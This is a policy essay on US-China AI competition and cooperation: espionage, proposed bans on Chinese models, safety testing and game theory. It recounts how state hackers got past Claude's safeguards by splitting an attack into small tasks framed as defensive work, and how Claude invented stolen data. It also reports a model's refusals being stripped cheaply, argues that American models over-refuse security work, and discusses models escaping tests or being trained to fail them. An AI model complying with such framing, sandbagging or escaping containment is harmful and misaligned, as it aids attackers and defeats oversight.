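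Some American companies benefit from China's AI laboratories. The House chairmen cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to these laboratories. Other American companies save money by using Chinese models. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told *Fortune* that everyone in the industry would welcome the price pressure. A hawk can reply that only the leading American laboratories keep the United States ahead, so their losses matter more than Replit's savings. That reply assumes that lost sales will lead to less research. So far, the evidence for this is a forecast. SiliconANGLE, for example, describes cheap Chinese models as a threat to the American laboratories' ability to raise capital, but names no research that anyone has cut.

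### Espionage and war

The best-documented case of Chinese state hackers using advanced AI involved an American model. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, which bases its account on Anthropic's report, describes how the hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can carry out long tasks on a computer. They attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

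People built the framework for the attack and supervised it. To get past Claude's safeguards, they broke the operation into small tasks and convinced Claude that it was helping to fix weaknesses in the targets' systems. Claude then used ordinary open-source hacking tools to survey the targets, find vulnerabilities, break in, and extract and assess data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, making several requests a second at its peak. Some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, because Claude had invented some of the data and credentials it reported taking. Others were unimpressed by the malware it wrote. Even so, the hackers had automated most of the labour of a spying operation, and models have improved a great deal since.

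People who put rivalry first see the case as confirmation that the Chinese state will use any AI it can get against the United States. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control every layer of the technology, partly to strengthen its military. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified before the committee in April, said that the technology China steals directly feeds its military.

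The House chairmen add that Chinese developers now give strong hacking abilities to everyone. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the Z.ai model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The tool and model don't identify the attacker, since anyone can download both.

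These are good reasons to fear Chinese hackers, but they do little to justify stopping Americans from using Chinese models. GTG-1002 used Claude, so a ban on Qwen in the United States would not have affected it. A ban also wouldn't take Z.ai's weights away from criminals who already have them. Chip controls and better screening of accounts address the danger more directly. A Just Security article urges the United States to keep its lead over China, but also argues that the two countries share an interest in security because criminals and terrorists could use either country's models against both.

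### Whether talks slow only one side

The argument against talks starts from the difference in openness between the two countries. American export rules, congressional hearings and many company disclosures are public, so Beijing can see whether Washington is keeping a promise to hold back. Washington can see much less of what Chinese laboratories and ministries are doing. A government that wants talks to go well may also put off measures that would offend the other side, and it loses their benefit in the meantime even if the talks fail.

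The Trump administration has delayed several such measures. In June, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese companies, but the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. In November it was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the rule would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and struck a warm tone hours before the House chairmen published their warning.

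But diplomacy did not stop Washington from acting. In the month of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department closed the remote-access gap in its chip controls and blacklisted a Singapore unit of Alibaba. The measures it postponed were penalties on Chinese companies, and American laboratories kept releasing stronger models throughout the year. Washington did take leading American models off the market in June, but because it was worried about hacking, not to honour a bargain with China.

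Just Security's article on distillation argues that a president can also gain bargaining power by postponing sanctions or making them depend on how China behaves. That works only if Beijing believes he will eventually impose them, and the article acknowledges that American responses to intellectual property theft have long been disappointing.

### Sacks's reading of the Hugging Face case

David Sacks and Sherman accept the same main facts of the Hugging Face case, but Sacks draws the opposite lesson. In his view, an American company needed a Chinese model because American developers had made their models refuse too many requests. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote in a post that Forlini quotes. If American models refused less, American defenders would not need GLM-5.2, and the case would give Washington no reason to cooperate with Beijing.

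Sacks also wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He and Cotton both want the United States to win, but Cotton worries about who made the model, while Sacks worries that American rules are driving customers away. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in July that the episode had spread the same fear more widely.

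The 2025 espionage campaign is a serious problem for Sacks's remedy. GTG-1002 got Claude's help by pretending to do defensive work, and a model that refused less would have been even easier to misuse. Sacks can answer that he wants to lift limits only on tasks "that Chinese models handle without issue", which attackers can already get done elsewhere. This is reasonable for routine tasks but weaker for difficult ones, because the best American models are still better at hacking than anything a criminal can download, and a provider can catch and ban its users, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Trusted access programmes would address most of Sacks's complaint at less risk, if defenders join them before an attack.

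### What is law and what is only proposed

In July the administration began to threaten Chinese developers directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on the 21st that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology and could sanction the companies responsible. He later wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist, and American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to anyone on it.

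Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Hugging Face could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in July 2026. This suggests that, contrary to an Axios report, listing a Chinese laboratory would not effectively cut off American access. Full financial sanctions would go further. Just Security expects them to affect payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese model weights.

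Accounts differ on whether the administration ever planned a complete ban. Axios reported on 20 July that the administration was considering one, but officials had distanced themselves from the report by the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. Brockman said he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about a ban. A week later, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) still described a ban as under discussion among a small group of advisers. Officials probably discussed a ban but never announced one, and by November they were considering disclosure instead.

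The technology industry organised against a ban anyway. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter entitled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Meta and Microsoft signed it, and OpenAI appeared on a longer list of signatories. Huang argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation. Forlini notes that the signatories also had business reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit can buy or adapt such models cheaply.

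Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, but he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He was more concerned with limiting chip exports, preventing distillation and testing all models for safety. Anthropic also has a stake, because it sells hosted models that compete with open ones. Still, Amodei's position shows that someone can put rivalry with China first and oppose a ban.

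Cotton and the House chairmen would not ban private use either, so companies such as Airbnb could go on using Qwen for customer support. Cotton proposes strict chip controls, support for American open models, and a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He is especially worried about defence contractors that write software with Cursor, because he believes that Chinese models may contain backdoors and write less secure code for Americans. The chairmen make 12 recommendations. The main ones include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

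In Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the executive branch 180 days to identify companies that carry out distillation attacks and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

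Washington has also listed Alibaba and one of its units, for other reasons. It named Alibaba a Chinese military company in June, according to *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026). In November it put Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, on the Entity List in a case about restricted chips. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

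| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Bar on DeepSeek at the Department of War and its contractors | In force |
| Entity List restrictions on Z.ai | In force |
| Military-company designation for Alibaba | In force since June 2026 |
| Entity List restrictions on Apex | In force since November 2026 |
| White House memo on distillation | Government policy since April 2026, but not a law and without penalties |
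| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, approved by a House committee in April 2026 |
| Bill to promote American open models | Bill, advancing in Congress in September 2026 |
| Entity List restrictions on DeepSeek and over 100 others | Approved by a panel, held back in June 2026 |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Bar on Chinese models across federal contract work | Proposed by Cotton and the House chairmen |
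| Mandatory disclosure of Chinese models | Under consideration in November 2026 |

### The same reasoning in Beijing

China has its own version of the leverage argument, and American officials supply much of the evidence for it. In a report on how China acquires AI technology, the House Select Committee on China writes that the United States and its allies "still control the key chokepoints", above all in chipmaking, and regrets that Washington has not fully exploited China's dependence. A Chinese planner who reads this has good reason to want domestic chips and models, even if they are worse. Cotton's wish to create dependencies through American models is another reason, as is the June order that took two of those models offline worldwide. Beijing required import licences for Nvidia's H200 even when Washington was willing to allow its sale, and according to Reuters, Chinese officials have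 considered restricting foreigners' access to China's best models.

Chinese officials and scholars also reject the American account of distillation. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, O'Brien reports. An analysis from Fudan University describes the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation, and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

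Guo's blanket denial is hard to believe, given how specific the American agencies and Anthropic have been about companies, accounts and methods. The Fudan analysis is more convincing about motive, since Kratsios complains about cheap competition in his memo. Chinese self-reliance is far from complete. The House Select Committee on China notes that Chinese developers still depend on foreign cloud computing, and if the security agencies are right, these developers also depend on the outputs of American models. In the statement containing his denial, Guo also called for more scientific and technological exchange between the two countries, and Beijing does not describe its policy as a withdrawal from the United States.

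## The view that rivals can cooperate on narrow shared risks

Advocates of narrow cooperation argue that some events would hurt both countries, and that the two can share some of the work of preventing them without handing over anything a rival could use.

### Events that would hurt both countries

Supporters of narrow cooperation usually start with the risk of terrorists and criminals using AI. American and Chinese experts wrote about this risk together in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, the essays argue that AI is too cheap and accessible for traditional arms control to manage easily, so the two countries need shared safety guidelines and crisis channels.

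Biology is probably the most serious case. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 13 countries, reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Other developers were about to publish the weights of similarly capable models without effective safeguards. A man-made epidemic could spread through both countries whichever one the model came from.

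Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it in time. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small example. Before the two presidents met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that more capable models could endanger both Americans and Chinese if people lost control of them.

An accident could also start a crisis if the other government mistook it for an attack. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American models before OpenAI knew its own were responsible. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI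 risks* (2026).

The two countries' interests overlap less in some of these areas than in others. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give up its own ability to hack the other. On hacking, then, cooperation can cover criminals and accidents but not state attacks. The governments also fear different things. China worries about what AI could do to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

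Sun (2026), a fellow at Tsinghua University, wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He is cautious about military cooperation, where he would build on principles the governments have already accepted and leave technical work for later. He sees more room for cooperation in civilian areas such as biosecurity and loss of control of AI.

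### Deciding what is safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to sort safe exchanges from dangerous ones. It distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons is an example of coordination, since each government carries it out alone. British and American testers collaborated when they examined an OpenAI model together.

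For any proposed exchange, Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions:

- Could the work make the most advanced AI more capable, including in harmful ways?
- Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? This is a worry about relative gains.
- Could it expose secrets in another field, such as the layout of a power grid?
- Could it give someone an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a jointly built tool?

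They put these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if a check uncovers something new about a model | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass the check |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, if they avoid national security details | No direct opening, but states can bend standards in their own favour |
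| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Possible, but the other side would probably notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse of computing power or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible if testers share ways to get the best out of a model | High for subjects such as hacking, low for subjects such as bias | Small for a list of questions, larger for joint testing |

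Verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. Verification here means checking a claim someone has made about an AI system or its hardware. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that. An evaluator who tries to discover what the model was trained on, or what it can do, may learn things the developer never meant to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

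Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as a shared definition of an AI incident and a list of the details a developer should report. Agreeing on one mostly requires the two sides to write down what both already know. The danger is political, because governments and companies have long used international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted and benefited from, but they consider such abuse by China the exception.

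Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits to later research. This matters because an exchange is often safe for the same reason that it is of limited use. For example, agreeing on a definition of an incident reveals no secrets, but does not prevent incidents. Verification could achieve more, but Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking the use of computing hardware as nascent, and mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour as inadequate for language models. Research on these methods is safer than using them, which could mean letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

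All 22 authors also gave Western affiliations, so Chinese officials might disagree about what is safe and what is sensitive. The four questions are still useful because they replace a general argument about trusting China with a specific one about what the two sides would exchange.

### The Singapore Consensus and aircraft makers

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It uses "areas of mutual interest" to mean research and information that developers can share with little risk to themselves. It cites the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but work together on safety information and standards because a crash of either company's plane may frighten passengers away from both.

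The reasoning applies well to commercial AI. A serious incident at one laboratory could expose the others to public hostility or strict laws, as the Consensus warns. But while Boeing has no use for a way to crash an Airbus, the Chinese and American militaries could each use a way to break into the other's AI systems. Information about how a model fails can help its developer repair it or help an enemy exploit it. The comparison therefore supports sharing a reporting standard, but gives much less support for sharing a detailed list of unrepaired flaws.

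Bengio and colleagues cover more areas than Bucknall and colleagues do. They include some risk evaluations as well as verification methods and risk-management standards, and they suggest that companies and governments share risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. They say research in these areas comes at "little to no competitive cost". That is hard to reconcile with their own section on AI agents, where they call poor reliability and security a leading obstacle to adoption. A laboratory that learned how to make agents reliable would have a better product to sell.

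The Consensus is presented as a scientific document and doesn't commit any government or company to anything. It also doesn't independently confirm the earlier paper, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Bengio and Bucknall contributed to both documents. It does add evidence that experts from leading Chinese and American organisations can agree on a fairly detailed list of problems.

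### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The participants are experts who don't negotiate for their governments, so they can try out ideas that officials can't yet endorse.

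The American and Chinese teams each had trouble telling what the other meant by basic terms, so they began by writing parallel lists of definitions, including Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. These lists are a protocol in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and writing them involved no secrets.

The participants also agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024, which Brookings (2025) cites as a point of pride. The order of events suggests that the dialogue may have helped, though it doesn't show where the two leaders got the idea.

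The newest proposals, as described by AsiaOne, appeared in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same term for very different degrees of autonomy.

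Sisson's rule would still let a general order such an attack. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, replied to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by proposing a stronger rule, under which each country would promise not to use AI at all to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be hard to verify from outside. Sun warned in the same publication that the human in a supposedly supervised military system often gives only formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

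Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The existing military hotline gives reason for doubt. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline that slow would fail in Jiang's example, where machines retaliate before people understand what happened. It could still help with an incident that unfolds over a week, as the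 Hugging Face break-in did.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, although they agreed in September to set up an incident channel. Xiao (2025), replying to Sisson, proposes that each country mark off the areas where cooperation is impossible, stop enlarging them, and exchange safety principles and good practice in the others. This is close to Bucknall and colleagues' approach, but comes from the Chinese side. Xiao thinks rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward, but measures that require trust in advance are unlikely to start soon.

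Other experts suggest starting with smaller steps. At a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first discuss a few incidents, partly from public information, and settle the rules for disclosure later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to build a test environment that a model can't escape. OpenAI's July accident shows why secure test environments matter, and a Chinese laboratory with equally capable models would face the same problem.

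### What Washington could learn by talking

Some former American officials support talks for reasons that most hawks would recognise. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu calls dialogue a matter of self-preservation, because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She asks whether Washington wants to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

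This partly answers the hawks' complaint about unequal openness, since the country that knows less about its rival has more to gain from an extra source of information. Chinese delegates might reveal which risks their laboratories take seriously, or which ministry can stop a release.

Chu's argument is less convincing because Chinese officials can hear it too. If they think their counterparts have come to look for weaknesses, they will prepare bland statements, and they can use the meetings to look for American weaknesses themselves. Talks probably reveal more about priorities and procedures than about technical flaws. A government would need to know the other side's priorities and procedures to judge whether an incident was an accident.

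### An example: a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose CAISI and a Chinese testing body both want to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They could share a test, but some parts of it are far more dangerous to share than others.

The testers need questions with correct answers, elicitation methods (the instructions and tools that get the best performance out of a model), a score above which they will treat the model as dangerous, and access to the model. The table applies Bucknall and colleagues' concerns to each of these requirements.

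| What the two bodies share | What each learns | What each gives away | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger threshold and a format for results | When the other would act | Very little | A developer could aim to finish just below the threshold |
| Scores | How much the other's models know | How much its own models know | A weapons programme could choose the most useful model |
| Questions and answers | Which knowledge the other's experts fear most | Its experts' view of what matters in making a weapon | A developer could use the questions to measure progress towards a dangerous model, or train a model to fail them |
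| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of a model | Techniques that may work on other models | Someone could use them to get better help with a weapon |
| Access to unreleased models | How the other's next models behave | Possible weaknesses in those models | A tester could copy outputs or tamper with the system |

The elicitation methods are especially sensitive because they directly improve a model's performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" once raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A method for drawing out information about pathogens from a model would help terrorists as much as testers.

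The questions are dangerous even if every answer comes from published work, because the selection would show what specialists consider important. A developer that had seen the questions could also train its model to get them wrong, and the model would pass as harmless while keeping most of its knowledge. The other side would then be worse off than with no test, because it would believe a false result.

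Sealed testing could solve part of this problem. The model would run in a closed environment where its owner can't read the test questions, the owner of the questions can't copy the model, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues report that early experiments have kept test data private in this way. Both sides would still have to trust that the environment had no backdoor and that the model tested was the one its developer planned to release.

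The two countries also need each other's help to different degrees. CAISI can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but only after publication. Results would be much more useful before publication, when the developer could still hold the weights back. A delay like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 would leave time for an agreed test. In return, American developers could report results for their hosted models, which Chinese testers can't download.

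The sensible bargain is therefore for each country to share the threshold, the format for results and perhaps sealed scores, but keep its questions and elicitation methods secret. This would reveal less than the joint tests that Britain and the United States carry out as allies. It would also do nothing about a developer that refused to take part, or about weapons work in a state laboratory.

Governments can also work on prevention without comparing models. The Singapore Consensus recommends worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone to turn a model's advice into a weapon. It also recommends shared filters that remove dangerous material from training data. These filters need the same care as the questions, because a filter precise enough to recognise dangerous papers would also help someone find them.

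*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes making safety testing a condition of market access, as an alternative to the two countries banning each other's models. A neutral body would set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test every model before release. Websites such as Hugging Face would have to check that foreign open-weight models had passed American safety certification. But Beijing already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it could easily see an American certificate as such a barrier. MacCarthy suggests that the governments start by exchanging information about risks and how to assess them, which is much more likely to happen.

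### Objections and replies

Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models safer and much more useful. If the two countries share such a method, the one behind may gain more from it. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the subject. Checking how much computing power a training run used, for example, probably won't improve anyone's model. Their argument is a good defence of verification and incident reporting, but it doesn't cover everything in the Singapore Consensus, which includes research on making agents reliable.

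Kahl accepts that the transparency needed to build confidence may also help spies or reveal military vulnerabilities, and that this may discourage governments. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth having even if relations got worse. The two militaries could exchange their principles for testing AI weapons and describe the process without showing any code. They could announce drone swarm exercises in advance and agree on ways to confirm that a message on a crisis line is not an AI forgery. The last measure is perhaps the easiest to defend, since a fake call from the other side's commander could harm either country.

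Hawks also fear that Beijing will use talks to delay American action. Lonergan's analysis partly addresses this fear. She classes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them avoid accidental escalation. These measures don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, so the talks wouldn't slow American laboratories. This doesn't resolve the concern about trade measures that Washington has postponed, and supporters of narrow cooperation would have a stronger case if they asked for technical talks to go ahead regardless of what happened on trade.

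### The Cold War comparison

Almost everyone who takes the middle position mentions the Cold War. The comparison holds on one important point: enemies can share a safety measure when each is safer if the other has it.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not set off a bomb. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

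Sheehan's test environments are a close match in AI. Americans are safer if a Chinese laboratory's unreleased models can't escape onto the internet, and Chinese people are safer if OpenAI's can't. The two sides could probably exchange general principles of containment on the same terms. Sharing the exact configuration of a working system would be riskier, because it could show an attacker, or a model, where to look for a way out.

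The comparison with nuclear arms control fails on verification, because AI gives an inspector much less to observe. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Instruments can measure the shaking from an underground explosion. But as Kahl explains, the same hacking software may sit in civilian and military networks, and a drone that runs AI may look exactly like one that doesn't.

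Kahl still cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on nuclear arsenals as reasons for hope. Both show that bitter rivals can reach agreements, but they covered material and weapons, which are much easier to count than copies of a file. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, flatly rejected arms control as a suitable model for AI at this stage. He cited the lack of data for such negotiations and the two countries' different views of the risks, and thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Most of Kahl's suggestions fit that advice, since the two militaries could define an incident or announce an exercise without inspecting each other's software.

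## Whether one side's gain must be the other's loss

Even a modest agreement, such as a promise to announce military exercises in advance, would make both the United States and China safer. An American who counted every Chinese gain as an American loss would have to reject such an agreement. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1980s how much governments care about a rival's gains. Simple arithmetic shows how strong that concern must be before it rules out a deal.

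### Weighing a rival's gain

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended the realist view that relative gains hinder cooperation. Realists start from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it much richer if its partner would gain even more, because the partner could later use that advantage to threaten it.

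Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examined the formula Grieco used to express this concern. The formula takes a state's gain and subtracts k times the gap between the two sides' gains, where k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. If the state would gain 25 and its partner 60, the gap is 35. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because the result is positive, the state should accept the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout pointed out that this contradicts Grieco's claim that states refuse such deals.

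The idea is easier to work with if we define a country's satisfaction as its own gain minus r times its rival's gain, with r between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the country ignores its rival, and at r = 1 a gain for the rival lowers the country's satisfaction as much as an equal loss of its own. Grieco's k converts to r = k/(1 + k), so k = 0.7 gives an r of about 0.41.

Suppose a deal is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and each country subtracts r times the other's gain from its own. Washington's satisfaction is then 4 − 6r, which is positive only if r is below two thirds. Beijing's is 6 − 4r, which is positive for every r from 0 to 1. The table also shows a disaster in which each country loses 10.

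| r | Washington's satisfaction with the deal | Beijing's satisfaction with the deal | Each side's satisfaction with the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | −10 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At r = 1 the two satisfactions add to zero for any deal, which is what zero-sum means. But the disaster then counts as no loss, because each country's suffering is offset by its rival's. If the disaster instead harmed the United States by 10 and China by 12, Washington's satisfaction would be +2. Someone with a fully zero-sum view would have no reason to pay to prevent an epidemic that hurt both countries equally, and should welcome one that hurt China slightly more. Hardly anyone in Washington believes this. Even Grieco's formula reaches r = 1 only if k is infinite.

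When r is below 1, some division of a joint gain will satisfy both sides. At r = 0.8, Washington would refuse the split that gives it 4 and Beijing 6, but an even split would leave each side with a satisfaction of 1. The 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips was a little like this change in the split, but it did not satisfy China hawks, who thought no realistic payment could make up for the military risk.

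The political scientist Steven Miller (2024) argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that important disputes between states are about dividing something, and that any division is zero-sum. This describes a contest for a fixed supply of chips well but cybercrime poorly, because the number of hospitals that criminals break into is not fixed and can fall in both countries.

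*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that a state's concern for relative gains comes from the constraints it faces and is not a fixed preference. In Miller's summary of Powell's later work, the concern depends on the security environment, including whether attackers have an advantage over defenders. On this account, a single r for the United States makes little sense. The value should be high for software that picks missile targets and low for a chatbot that answers Airbnb's customers.

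The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but matter less when there are more states. As a rough illustration, suppose Washington worried equally about China and Russia and subtracted r times their average gain from its own. It would then value a deal that gave the United States 4, China 6 and Russia nothing at 4 − 3r, which is positive even at r = 1.

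In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his assumptions, and that Powell had left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof of his result. Even if Snidal is right, his point is only limited reassurance about AI, because just two countries have leading AI industries.

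### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Each government often has to decide whether to hold back when the other might not. Suppose each can choose restraint, making its laboratories test dangerous models thoroughly before release, or racing, letting them rush ahead. Changing only the payoff for racing while the other holds back can lead to very different advice.

| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
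|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Let p be the chance that Beijing holds back. For Washington, holding back is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above two thirds.

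In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington does better by racing whatever Beijing does. Racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if Beijing holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if Beijing races. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if neither raced. Trust doesn't help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue that AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, since a race is normally for something that only one side can have. A provider can shut people out of a model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use of a model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can run DeepSeek's models, for instance. The "stag" that the two countries could win by cooperating consists of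 commercial gains for both and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating.

This argument shows that AI can benefit both countries, but not that a country gains more when both hold back than when it races and the other holds back. Two armies can run the same model, but the one that gets it six months earlier may still win a war. To establish that AI is a stag hunt, Babic and Wong would need to show that a country gains little by getting ahead.

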